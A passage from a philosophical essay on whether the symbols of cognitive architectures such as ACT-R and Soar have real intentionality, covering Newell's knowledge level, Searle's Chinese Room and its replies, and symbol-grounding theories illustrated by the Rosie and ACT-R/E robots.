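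In *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988), a short commentary on Dennett's book, Newell asked how the two notions are related. He gave his own view in September 1988 in the AIList Digest, an electronic newsletter for AI researchers. He had come to see the knowledge level as "just another systems level". He wrote that an observer who uses it is no more taking an intentional stance than an engineer who talks about a circuit is taking an "electronic-circuits stance".

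The comparison with a circuit is less convincing than it sounds, because an engineer can measure a circuit, but by Newell's own account no physical structure in the agent is its knowledge, which "can never be actually in hand". He also defined knowledge by what one can ascribe to an agent. His definition of the knowledge level therefore involves an observer, even if the observer does not create the facts that make an ascription succeed.

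Dennett and Newell also wanted different things from a theory. In a 1993 review of Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Dennett agreed that it was time to unify cognitive science, but described his own efforts as proto-theories, too metaphorical and impressionistic to serve as a model for a unified theory. Newell was committed to a symbol level beneath the knowledge level, and Soar, his running program, had to produce the behaviour.

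Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, defend Newell's realism by reading him as a pragmatist in the tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. For these philosophers, what a concept amounts to depends on its practical effects. Young and West argue that knowledge is real because it changes the physical world, as when a blueprint leads to a building. (They also quote Newell as saying that the intentional stance is "unalterably separated from the physical". In fact he praised Dennett for abandoning that doctrine.)

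The pragmatist reading suits Newell, who said he drew his concept of knowledge from the everyday practice of AI. It helps less with the question of aboutness, because a blueprint can have enormous effects and still, like a book, have only derived intentionality.

### Aboutness assumed

Towards the end of his 1981 paper, Newell concedes that the knowledge level "does not itself explain the notion of aboutness; rather, it assumes it", which limits what one can conclude from it. Saying that the robot knows Room 12 is on the left already assumes that it has a state about Room 12. Newell leaves the explanation of aboutness partly to the symbol level, where symbols designate external things, and partly to the mechanisms below that make designation possible.

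Designation could not explain error, and describing the robot arm that treats red mugs as blocks at the knowledge level makes it no easier to judge whether the arm is mistaken. Two observers can both predict that it will pick up the mug but disagree about its goals and beliefs. One can say that it wants blocks and falsely believes that one is in front of it, while the other can say that it wants either blocks or red mugs and correctly believes that one of these is in front of it.

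The agent's later behaviour may favour one description over the other. If the agent weighs each object it picks up and puts the mug back, the first observer can say that it has discovered its mistake, while the second must revise the goal they attributed to it. If it never treats mugs and blocks differently, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

The knowledge level lets an observer attribute false beliefs to a system without explaining what makes a belief false. Describing a Soar agent in terms of beliefs already assumes that its states are about the world, so the description cannot serve as proof that they are.

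### What a correct prediction proves

Still, if predictions from knowledge and goals keep succeeding as conditions change, the system's behaviour must depend flexibly on information about its surroundings. "It wants to reach Room 12 and knows that the room is on the left" predicts the behaviour of a cart wired to turn left at every junction as well as it predicts the delivery robot's, until someone blocks the left corridor. A Soar agent that knows another route will then take it, while the cart will run into the barrier.

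Predictions based on an agent's knowledge are a better test when the agent has learned that knowledge for itself than when a programmer supplied it. According to Young and West, modellers usually analyse a task at the knowledge level first and then translate that knowledge directly into the architecture's symbols. If a programmer decides that an agent should know where Room 12 is and writes rules to match, the programmer can then predict from that knowledge that the agent will turn left. A correct prediction mainly shows that the programmer wrote the rules competently.

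John McCarthy, a founder of AI, applied the language of belief to much simpler machines. In a 1979 essay on ascribing mental qualities to machines, he gave a thermostat only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. It had no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he called them legitimate. They become useful with machines whose workings are complicated or only partly known.

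Critics find this far too generous, since if a thermostat has beliefs, it is no achievement for Soar to have them. Newell could answer that the thermostat's knowledge fits on three lines, and that an agent with only finite knowledge would be "extraordinarily limited". Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* focuses more on what a device's states are about. Very little about a simple thermostat ties its states to room temperature, because someone could connect the same device to something else and it would regulate that instead. As a device gains sensors and ways of acting, it fits fewer surroundings, and it becomes less arbitrary to say what its states are about. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real belief suddenly begins.

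By this measure, the adding model is closer to the thermostat than one might expect. Its records link 5 to 6 and 6 to 7, but they could equally well represent the floors of a building or the days of a month. A robot using the delivery robot's map in the wrong building would soon hit a wall, so that map fits far fewer places.

Dennett replied more fully in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern in some data is real if one can describe the data more briefly by using the pattern than by listing every item. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid. A person who watches for gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell, though with occasional errors. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in behaviour.

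This answers the charge of generosity. "It wants to get to Room 12" replaces a long list of rule firings and still applies when a corridor is blocked in a way nobody anticipated, whereas a thermostat's beliefs are no simpler to describe than its switch. But Dennett accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. The agent that never distinguishes mugs from blocks could be such a case. People who demand original intentionality want that deeper fact, which Dennett doubts exists even for human beings, though John Searle is sure that it does.

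### Goals that are not yet intentions

Even someone who ascribes beliefs and goals to a program may hesitate to say that it intends anything. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, draws on philosophy and psychology to list what people expect of an intention. Much of the list concerns time. An intention stores the result of a decision, commits the person to acting on it later and lets them make other plans that depend on it. For example, someone who intends to buy bread today can plan to make a sandwich tomorrow.

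People also expect an agent to have the skill to do what it intends. If a beginner trying to hit the bullseye succeeds once in three throws, most people would attribute the hit to luck. They expect an agent to be able to report its current intention clearly and truthfully. Finally, an intention should control behaviour by connecting a general aim to particular objects and movements, guiding and monitoring progress, and, where necessary, taking effect only when something triggers it. For example, a dieter might resolve to skip dessert and remember this on opening the menu.

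Bridewell applies the list to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo has the skill, and its move also serves as a report of what it is doing. But it chooses each move afresh, with no commitment carried over from the previous one.

ACT-R's adding model does little better. Its goal chunk records a decision that the programmer made. The model can add within a small range of numbers, and one of its rules monitors progress in a rudimentary way by comparing the count with the second number. It cannot report what it is doing, and it has no plans for later.

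The Soar delivery agent comes closer when it compares two turns and selects one, which resembles intending something in the moment. To intend to deliver a parcel at three o'clock, the agent would also need a lasting record of its decision and a way to bring that record back into working memory at three. Until then, the record would have to affect its other choices, so that it turned down a conflicting job and saved enough battery for the trip. The agent should not reconsider the decision whenever a new option appeared, but it should find another route if the lift broke down. If someone asked about its plans, its answer should come from the same record that controlled its behaviour.

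Ordinary memories and rules could probably do all of this, so whether ACT-R or Soar has intentions depends mainly on the particular model. Bridewell does not treat the list as complete, and he accepts that many systems will need only part of it. His method is to build a model that meets the current list, reject it as insufficient, and add whatever is still missing to the list. He wants researchers who claim that a system has intentions to name the specific functions that justify the claim. That would make such claims much easier to check, although a sceptic could agree that the robot had passed every test and still deny that anything inside it was about Room 12.

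## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough

The philosopher John Searle imagined doing by hand everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese, and he concluded that he would still understand no Chinese. If he is right, the rules and memories of ACT-R or Soar cannot by themselves make a symbol be about anything, however well the program performs.

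### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say.

Searle pictures himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. Unknown to him, one batch contains background information about restaurants, another is a story and another is a list of questions about the story. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what any of the writing is about.

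One can set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion, expanding slightly on the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could run any program for answering questions in Chinese, by following its instructions by hand.
2. That person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
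4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese, whichever program it is.

Searle applies the same reasoning to every mental state that is about something. He argues against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind. Much work with ACT-R assumes only weak AI, since a model that predicts how long people take to recall a fact is useful whether or not the model recalls anything.

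Searle counts Newell and Simon among his opponents. He reports that in 1963 they claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that people have, and he attributes the view that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system to a 1979 lecture by Newell. Searle's argument applies directly to that view. In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, Dyer (1990) describes Searle's arguments as attacks on the physical symbol system hypothesis, but the 1975 hypothesis concerns only intelligent action, and the room in Searle's story does act intelligently.

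### ACT-R worked by hand

Suppose a clerk runs ACT-R's adding model on paper. Someone has replaced the numerals with marks she has never seen, which doesn't change how the model runs. Each chunk is a card that pairs two marks, the four rules are written in English on a sheet, and the slots are boxes drawn on a page. After six rule firings, the sum box contains the mark for 7, but she doesn't know that she has been adding.

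In a larger model several cards might match a request, and she would have to calculate which to use. The basic part of ACT-R's activation equation makes a memory stronger the more often and the more recently the model has used it. For each past use of a card, she divides 1 by the square root of the number of seconds since that use. She then adds up the results and takes the natural logarithm:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

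A card that she used 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago scores ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51. A card that she used once, 25 seconds ago, scores ln(0.2), or about −1.61, so she picks the first. She understands these scores, unlike the marks, but she can learn from them only how often and how recently she has used a card. She may also notice that the cards form a chain, but she cannot tell that the marks stand for numbers.

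Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, provides a way to test whether the numbers matter. He argues that Searle's intuition is most persuasive when the items a program manipulates are also the items that are supposed to represent things. In a typical symbolic program, the token ELEPHANT is both, and the program would work just as well if the token were labeled APPLE. In many neural networks, by contrast, a pattern of activity across many nodes represents an elephant. Each node has its own effects but represents nothing alone. If the patterns for elephant and dog are swapped, the network stops working properly.

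ACT-R's activations help determine which chunk the model retrieves, but each activation belongs to a whole chunk and plays no part in making that chunk about five rather than six. If the clerk swapped two marks everywhere, she would do the same calculations and reach the same answer with the marks swapped. Modellers can also specify how similar two chunks are, so that a request for a fact about 5 sometimes retrieves one about 6. These similarity values do reflect what the chunks are supposed to mean, but usually because the modeller chose them to do so. The numerical part of ACT-R therefore makes it a better model of memory but does not protect it from Searle's argument. Chalmers himself does not endorse the argument even against symbolic programs, because a token might represent something through its relations to other tokens.

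In Searle's view, the equations are just another part of the program. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) imagines a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the work of part of a neural network. None of them understands Chinese, and one man with a rule book could do the same computation step by step.

### Does the whole system understand?

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored characters understands Chinese, and that the man is only a component, like a computer's processor. On this view, premise 1 is false as stated, because the system runs the program and the man only helps run it.

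This objection applies well to ACT-R. The clerk matches rules and retrieves chunks, as the architecture does, while the model's knowledge is on the cards and the rule sheet. Nobody thought the architecture alone had beliefs about numbers, so it is unsurprising that the clerk has no beliefs about the marks.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

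Memorising the rules restores premise 1, but critics can then reject premise 3. Running a program might create a mind distinct from whoever runs it, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. The philosopher David Cole supports it by imagining questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would not be Searle's, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is not evidence that nobody does.

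Searle complains that people who give the systems reply simply insist that the system must understand. That is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the reply as proof of understanding, but Searle's argument depends on premise 3, and his critics need only show that he has not established it. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding without affecting the person's own consciousness. Many people share that reaction, but it falls well short of the decisive refutation that Searle claims. One can doubt that the adding model's few cards and four rules amount to a second mind, but the reason for doubt is how little the model does, and the clerk's ignorance gives no further reason.

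### Would a body or a simulated brain help?

People who give the robot reply reject none of Searle's premises and agree that a program alone does not understand, but they say that a program in a robot with a camera and limbs could. Searle answers by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out drive the motors. He knows none of this and still only matches shapes.

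Suppose the clerk sits between the camera and the robot arm from the earlier example, turning one set of marks into another. When someone slides the red block to the left, the arm still reaches further left, so by Newell and Simon's definition her marks designate the block. Searle would conclude that designation is not enough for intentionality.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, objected in 1980 that Searle had tested only one kind of connection between symbols and the world. A connection that runs through a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind, but it does not follow that every kind is wrong. The disagreement turns partly on what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Many philosophers hold that this depends on the thinker's interactions with the world. Searle holds that it depends on what happens inside the head, and Chalmers quotes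 him as saying that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat. If Searle is right, adding a camera cannot supply what the program lacks. If content does depend on the world, robots that run ACT-R or Soar might still have intentionality, regardless of what the man in Searle's example knows.

Another proposal, the brain simulator reply, is a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds this odd coming from people who hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like those neurons. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firing, not the brain's power to produce intentional states. Since the man clearly doesn't understand Chinese, defenders of this reply must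 also reject premise 3 and say that something other than the man understands it.

Their best argument is a thought experiment about replacing a real brain a little at a time. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons with artificial ones that send exactly the same signals. The patient, Otto, goes on talking as before. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, pointed out in 1980 that on Searle's view such a patient would eventually stop meaning anything by his words. Searle would therefore have to accept that Otto could lose his understanding without any change in his behaviour, though the case does not prove that Otto keeps it.

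Chalmers also challenges Searle's general principle that syntax, the manipulation of symbols by their form, is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning. Neurons fire according to physical laws that do not refer to meaning, yet people's thoughts have meaning. Searle could answer that physical laws describe what the brain's own material does, whereas a program is defined without reference to any material. That answer distinguishes brains from programs, but he would still need to explain why the material matters.

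Even if the brain simulator reply succeeds, it gives little reason to think that ACT-R understands anything, because ACT-R does not simulate individual neurons. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reject Searle's argument that computation in general cannot produce understanding, but they agree that the room does not understand Chinese and think that traditional symbol-manipulating programs use the wrong kind of computation. One can therefore reject Searle's conclusion about simulated brains but still accept it for ACT-R and Soar.

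### Simon and Eisenstadt's answer

Herbert Simon answered Searle from the symbol-system side in *A Chinese Room that Understands* (Simon and Eisenstadt, 2002), which separates two versions of strong AI. The "logical" version is that any program that passes the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as a person, necessarily understands. The "empirical" version is that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt accept that Searle refuted the logical version but deny that he weakened the empirical one.

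Simon and Eisenstadt also want a testable definition of understanding. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, they say that someone who understands a word uses its "intension" (with an s), which determines what the word applies to. For "cat", this might be a procedure for telling whether an animal is a cat. They discuss three AI programs and argue that computers can acquire intensions by associating words with things they detect through sensors. They conclude that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because anyone can inspect a program to see how it works. They compare the Chinese room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer.

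Simon and Eisenstadt conclude more than their evidence supports. Rapaport, a computer scientist who reviewed the book containing their chapter, notes that each of the three programs covers only part of language understanding, though he considers the chapter progress. A program that recognises cats through a sensor also has a connection to cats, so its success would not show that a program alone is enough. Simon and Eisenstadt's position is close to the robot reply, but adds inspection as a way to check the connection. Inspection can reveal what makes a Soar agent label something a block, but it does not solve the problem of the mislabelled red mug.

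### Storms, sums and chess

Searle also argues that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. His 1990 article adds that simulating digestion will not digest a pizza. A model reproduces only some features of the thing it models.

For some processes, however, a simulation seems to be an instance of the real thing. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a computer running such a program plays chess or merely simulates playing it. The moves, at least, are real, and an opponent can lose to the computer. Rapaport argues similarly that a photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book, because copying preserves the structure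 that holds the information.

Searle applies his argument to arithmetic too. He says that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means 4. Yet he also says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". "Doing a sum" can therefore mean either producing the right answer by a suitable procedure or having thoughts about numbers. ACT-R's adding model does a sum in the first sense, but whether it has thoughts about numbers is the question in dispute.

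Whether a simulation of a process is also an instance of it depends on what defines the process. Chess played with pebbles is still chess because its rules define it by the permitted moves, but a storm requires air and water, so a numerical simulation of one is not a storm. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, including its causes and effects, so a program that played the same role would have the state. Searle instead compares intentionality to photosynthesis and milk production, which depend on particular causal powers.

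Matching human behaviour more closely could not decide between these views, since both allow that a simulation might behave exactly like a person. Deciding between them would take a well-supported theory of intentionality that explained whether it depends on a system's organisation or its material. The answer might also differ from one part of cognition to another. Storing and retrieving a record could be like chess, which a program really plays, so that ACT-R really does retrieve things, while understanding the record could be more like a storm, which a program only simulates.

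### Does computation depend on an observer?

The Chinese room was meant to show that syntax does not guarantee meaning. Searle later argued that an object's physical properties don't determine its syntax either, so whether it runs a program depends on an observer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address, he points out that the 0s and 1s computers use are not physical properties like mass. People assign them to voltages, or to anything else suitable. On the standard definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules matches the program's structure.

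This is a more direct threat to ACT-R and Soar as theories of the human mind. If Searle is right, people could only choose to describe a brain as matching rules against working memory, not discover that it does so in the way they discovered that the heart pumps blood. Newell, by contrast, regarded the program level as a real level of a computer system.

Preston distinguishes Searle's claim that everything computes from his claim that computation is relative to observers. Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation that included causal relations among a program's states could probably exclude the wall, but he considers the dependence on observers the deeper problem. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he left open that someone might yet give a clear sense to the claim that brains are intrinsically digital computers.

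According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Chalmers and Ned Block reply that a computer must pass through a matching series of states and also be organized so that different input would have led to different states. For example, the adding model would have retrieved different chunks if given 4 and 3. Matching the molecules in a wall to a single run does not make the wall respond correctly to new sums. The philosopher John Haugeland adds that a system with symbols must be able to write and read them reliably.

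These replies also weaken Searle's deeper objection. Although people choose which voltage to call 1, they do not choose which states cause which others. The philosopher Georges Rey argues that a property can be independent of observers even if physics does not define it. Searle would answer that a pump, unlike a computer, is defined by a particular physical effect. But a reliable pattern of causes is as physical as a flow of blood, so the critics have the better case. If they are right, a brain or a laptop can really run a program, but it does not follow that the program's symbols mean anything.

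### What a sound argument would establish

Even if Searle's argument survives every objection, its conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He claims only that running a program is not enough by itself to produce thought. He accepts that machines can think, because humans are machines that think. In his 1990 article, he adds that he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, or that only biological systems can. Brains also run programs under some description, so running a program does not prevent thought.

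If Searle is right, nobody could prove from an ACT-R or Soar model's rules, chunks and equations alone that its symbols are about anything. If two machines ran the same Soar agent but differed in some other way, one might have thoughts about Room 12 while the other had none. Searle thinks a machine would also need a causal power equivalent to the brain's, which he later linked closely to consciousness. Defenders of the robot reply would look instead at how each machine is connected to the corridor and the door.

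## Hand-written, learned and perceived symbols

Even if running a program is not enough for intentionality, where the program's symbols came from may matter. A programmer may have typed them in, the agent may have stored them after trying something out, or a person may have taught them to a robot by showing it an object.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have more than derived meaning. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to other Chinese words, never to what any of them means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks a language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would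 be impossible for someone learning a first language, whose position is closer to that of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

Harnad thinks that adding a camera would fall far short of connecting a system's symbols to the world, because something would still have to pick out the horses in the image. He proposes building symbols from two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations copy what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and let a system judge how alike two inputs are. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else the system might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections, and the system would then apply the name "horse" to whatever has them.

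Other symbols can inherit this connection. A system with grounded symbols for horses and stripes can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", and could recognise the first zebra it met. Harnad thinks the system must also be able to combine its names into statements, because producing "horse" whenever a horse appears is not enough for meaning. His final test is whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He accepts that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning", but thinks a system that passed with the full range of human abilities would be as close as anyone could get.

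### Three theories of content

Harnad explains how to connect a symbol to horses but says less about what makes a particular use of the symbol wrong. Philosophers have tried to explain both what a state is about and how it can be mistaken with several theories of content.

Fred Dretske based his account of mental content on information. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the circumstances, there would be no smoke without one. This definition leaves no room for error, because a state that also occurs without a fire does not carry that information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske used learning to explain how error is possible. During training, a teacher's corrections tie a learner's internal state to one kind of thing. Afterwards the state keeps that content, and the learner can misapply it. Dretske later explained error in terms of function.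 If a state comes to control behaviour because it indicates something, then indicating that thing becomes its function, which it can fail to perform.

Suppose a robot learns "block" during a week in which it sees only blocks and balls, and the next week it labels a red mug a block. Dretske can call this an error. Jerry Fodor objected to relying on a learning period because a mug would have triggered the same state if one had turned up during training, so the state would have indicated blocks-or-mugs all along. Replying that the teacher would have corrected the robot makes the teacher's idea of a block the standard.

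In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, a representation's content depends on the history of the mechanisms that use it. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog shoots out its tongue. Frogs have this mechanism because enough of these signals led their ancestors to food. The signal is therefore about food, and it is false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. Even a signal that is usually false can keep its content if its occasional successes explain why the mechanism exists.

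Millikan's theory is probably the best of the three accounts of error, but it makes history essential to having beliefs. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical copy of him. On Millikan's theory, the copy would at first have no beliefs, even though it would talk just as Davidson did.

In inferential-role theories, a symbol's meaning depends instead on how a system uses it now. Anyone who infers "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" and "B", means conjunction by "and". Laird's procedural semantics is similar but also includes perception and action. Error is hard to explain in these theories. If everything a robot does with its "block" symbol helps to fix the symbol's meaning, then treating mugs as blocks is part of that meaning and not a mistake. Defenders must separate the inferences that fix meaning from those that only reflect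 opinions, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do this. Even a consistent set of records can be false, so some inferential-role theorists add a causal link to settle what a symbol refers to.

### A map, a lift and a red block

Suppose the delivery robot has three things in memory. A programmer typed in that Room 12 is to the left of the junction. The robot timed its own deliveries and recorded that the lift is slow in the mornings. Someone taught it the word "red" by showing it coloured blocks and correcting its answers.

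| What is in memory | Information (Dretske) | Functional history (Millikan) | Inferential role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in: Room 12 is on the left | Carries information only through the programmer, who also gave it its function | Can be false, but by a standard that comes from the programmer's purpose | Has content if the robot plans routes with it |
| Learned from results: the lift is slow | Has content of its own if the timings are why it now guides the robot | Has content of its own if the robot keeps it because it leads to success | Has the same content as a typed-in record with the same role |
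| Taught by showing: "red" | Has content of its own, though the teacher's corrections settle which property it indicates | Has the function of sorting things as the teacher does | Has little content until the robot can reason with it |

The theories disagree most about the typed-in record. If someone moves Room 12's sign to another door, the record stays the same, so any connection it has with the building depends on the programmer. To an inferential-role theorist this doesn't matter, because if the programmer had typed in the record about the lift, the robot would use it in the same way, so it would have the same content.

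The robot's own discovery also depends on people to some extent. A programmer decided that arriving on time counts as success, and may have supplied the symbols for "lift" and "morning". An ACT-R model that adds 5 and 2 by counting up to 7, then stores the sum, has the same limitation. The stored fact is new to the model, but the model already had the symbols for 5, 2 and 7, and learning a fact does not ground the symbols it contains.

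ACT-R and Soar modellers commonly type in symbols by hand, and Young and West defend the practice against the charge that the symbols are too simple. They argue that a modeller can leave out any part of a representation that doesn't influence the task. They accept that this sidesteps hard questions about representation, and that the symbols should be regarded as "task-bound simplifications". In the adding model, for example, 7 comes after 6, but nothing marks it as odd or as more than 3. That may be harmless in a model of how long counting takes, but it matters more for an inferential-role theory, on which a symbol with so few connections has very little content. A fuller set of connections would help, although on Harnad's view it would only link symbols to more symbols, as a longer dictionary does.

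### What Rosie learned and what its engineers supplied

Rosie is a Soar agent that learns words and tasks from a person's typed instructions. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version with a robot arm, a depth-sensing camera and a table of foam blocks.

When the instructor used a new word such as "orange", the agent asked whether the word described a colour, a size or a shape. It then created an internal symbol, linked the symbol to the word, and passed the object to a colour classifier as an example. The classifier measured the object's average levels of red, green and blue and compared them with those of earlier examples. Training determined what each word meant, so an instructor could have taught the agent to use "red" for a shape.

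The agent needed an average of one example per colour to name the colour of all 12 test objects correctly, and 1.5 examples per size to do the same for size. It named 96% of shapes correctly after an average of 12.9 examples per shape. After about three examples of each of six prepositions, including "left" and "near", it judged 94% of 144 arrangements correctly. For verbs, it needed an average of 1.26 examples per type of command to carry out every test command correctly. Two examples of moving one object to the right of another were enough for all 64 versions of that command. In a separate run that mixed the different kinds of word, the agent started 24 exchanges with the instructor over the first command, but by the end it could act on a command without asking any questions.

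This is close to what Harnad proposed. The classifier serves as a categorical representation, and the agent can recognise a combination of colour and shape that it has never seen, much as Harnad's system recognises a zebra. But the engineers chose colour, size and shape as the properties to measure, and wrote the software that measures them. They also supplied a grammar, tests for whether two objects line up, and basic actions such as picking up and putting down. The agent learned which colours count as "red", which alignments count as "left of" and which sequence of actions counts as "store". It could not have learned "heavy", because nothing in the system measured weight.

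Mininger (2016), in *Interactively Learning Strategies*, extended Rosie to a mobile robot that drives around a building with many rooms. Rosie's language system, described in *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning* (Lindes, Mininger and colleagues, 2017), also runs within Soar. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022), an instructor taught Rosie to guard a simulated barracks. Rosie learned, for instance, to fetch a fire extinguisher for any sentry post without one and to keep patrolling until the relieving officer arrived. The lesson took 17 minutes and involved 224 tasks. Rosie then guarded the barracks for 28 minutes, with some variations, and completed 389 tasks without asking a question.

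The guard demonstration is a much more impressive feat of task learning than the tabletop tests, but it is weaker evidence of grounding. The tabletop agent had to learn what "red" looked like. In the guard demonstration, Rosie began with knowledge of the objects, people and places in the barracks, and the simulation identified every object for it without error.

### Robots that run ACT-R

Standard ACT-R's visual world is limited to a computer screen. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes a version adapted for robots at the US Naval Research Laboratory, with added modules for reasoning about three-dimensional space and changes to vision and movement. Outside software converts camera images into objects, so the architecture receives descriptions of objects and controls only how they are processed afterward.

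One ACT-R/E model learns to follow another person's gaze, as infants do in their first year. At first it has a strong tendency to look at objects at random and rarely uses its rule for looking where a caregiver's face is pointing. It gets a small reward when it looks at the same object as the caregiver. Following the caregiver's gaze earns this reward more often than looking at random does, so the model gradually uses that rule more. Its accuracy fell within the margin of error for infants in all three age groups, and a robot running the model learned to follow people's gaze to objects in a room.

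The programmers had already written the gaze-following rule, and learning changed only how often the model used it. The model's experience did not change what its symbols for faces and toys stood for, whereas Rosie's training changed which objects a symbol applied to.

Another robot learned to play hide and seek. It tried hiding near various objects, heard from the seeker whether each place was good, and worked out which features made it good. For example, an object it could get inside was better than one it could only get on top of. It later used this knowledge to search for people who were hiding. The robot learned these facts from its own results, as with the record about the slow lift. But when the researchers added unfamiliar objects, they told the robot some of the objects' features, including size and whether they were transparent. The robot therefore learned that transparent objects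 make bad hiding places, but it could not always see which ones were transparent.

A robot can also use a model to represent a person. In one experiment, a robot listened to people retelling a story while running an ACT-R/E model of the storyteller's memory. If the model predicted that the storyteller had lost their place after an interruption, the robot repeated the last thing they had said. Among the 11 people in the group that received help, the robot helped everyone who seemed to need it. The model's memory failure represented the storyteller's partly because the robot updated the model as the story went on, and partly because the researchers had decided to use the model that way.

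### Müller's dilemma

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that no purely computational system could ground its own symbols, even if it interacted with the world. If the system computes with symbols that already mean something, its computing presupposes those meanings and cannot be their source. If its symbols are meaningless, it has to acquire meanings without wanting, noticing or intending anything, because those states are already about something. Müller thinks this is impossible, so he concludes that anyone who believes the mind is a digital computer must also accept that some of its meanings are innate.

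Müller thinks it impossible because every use of a word has many causes. When someone says "gold", the word has causal links to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He follows Hilary Putnam in holding that the speaker's desire to refer to the metal picks out the relevant link.

Rosie fits this argument quite well. When an instructor shows it an orange triangle and calls it "orange", the camera image depends on the object's colour, size and shape, and on the lighting. The instructor determines which of these the word refers to by answering the agent's question, and the engineers chose the possible answers in advance. The agent does not need a desire to refer to colours, because the intentions of the instructor and engineers determine what "orange" refers to.

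As a general proof, however, the argument seems to rule out too much, because its central premise has little to do with computers. If nothing can acquire meaning without first having desires, then living things could not have acquired it either. Müller can reply that evolution built the first meanings into brains. But evolution has no desires, so a process without intentions must be able to single out one causal link among many. Millikan's frogs show how this might happen. Their signals are causally linked to light, shadows and flies, but food is what kept their ancestors alive. Müller needs a further reason to think that learning in a machine could never single out a link in this way.

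Putnam's point also concerns words in a public language, where speakers' intentions plainly matter, so it doesn't show that every internal state needs an intention behind it. Müller is more cautious about behaviour, and says he has found no limit to what purely computational machines can do. He also notes that some roboticists disagree with him, including Luc Steels, who declared in the title of a 2008 chapter that the symbol grounding problem had been solved.

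### A robot built to Searle's analysis

In his work on intentionality, John Searle distinguishes mental states that are supposed to match the world, such as perceptions, memories and beliefs, from those that are satisfied when the world comes to match them, such as actions, plans and desires. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) uses this distinction to organise a robot controller that has no symbolic rules.

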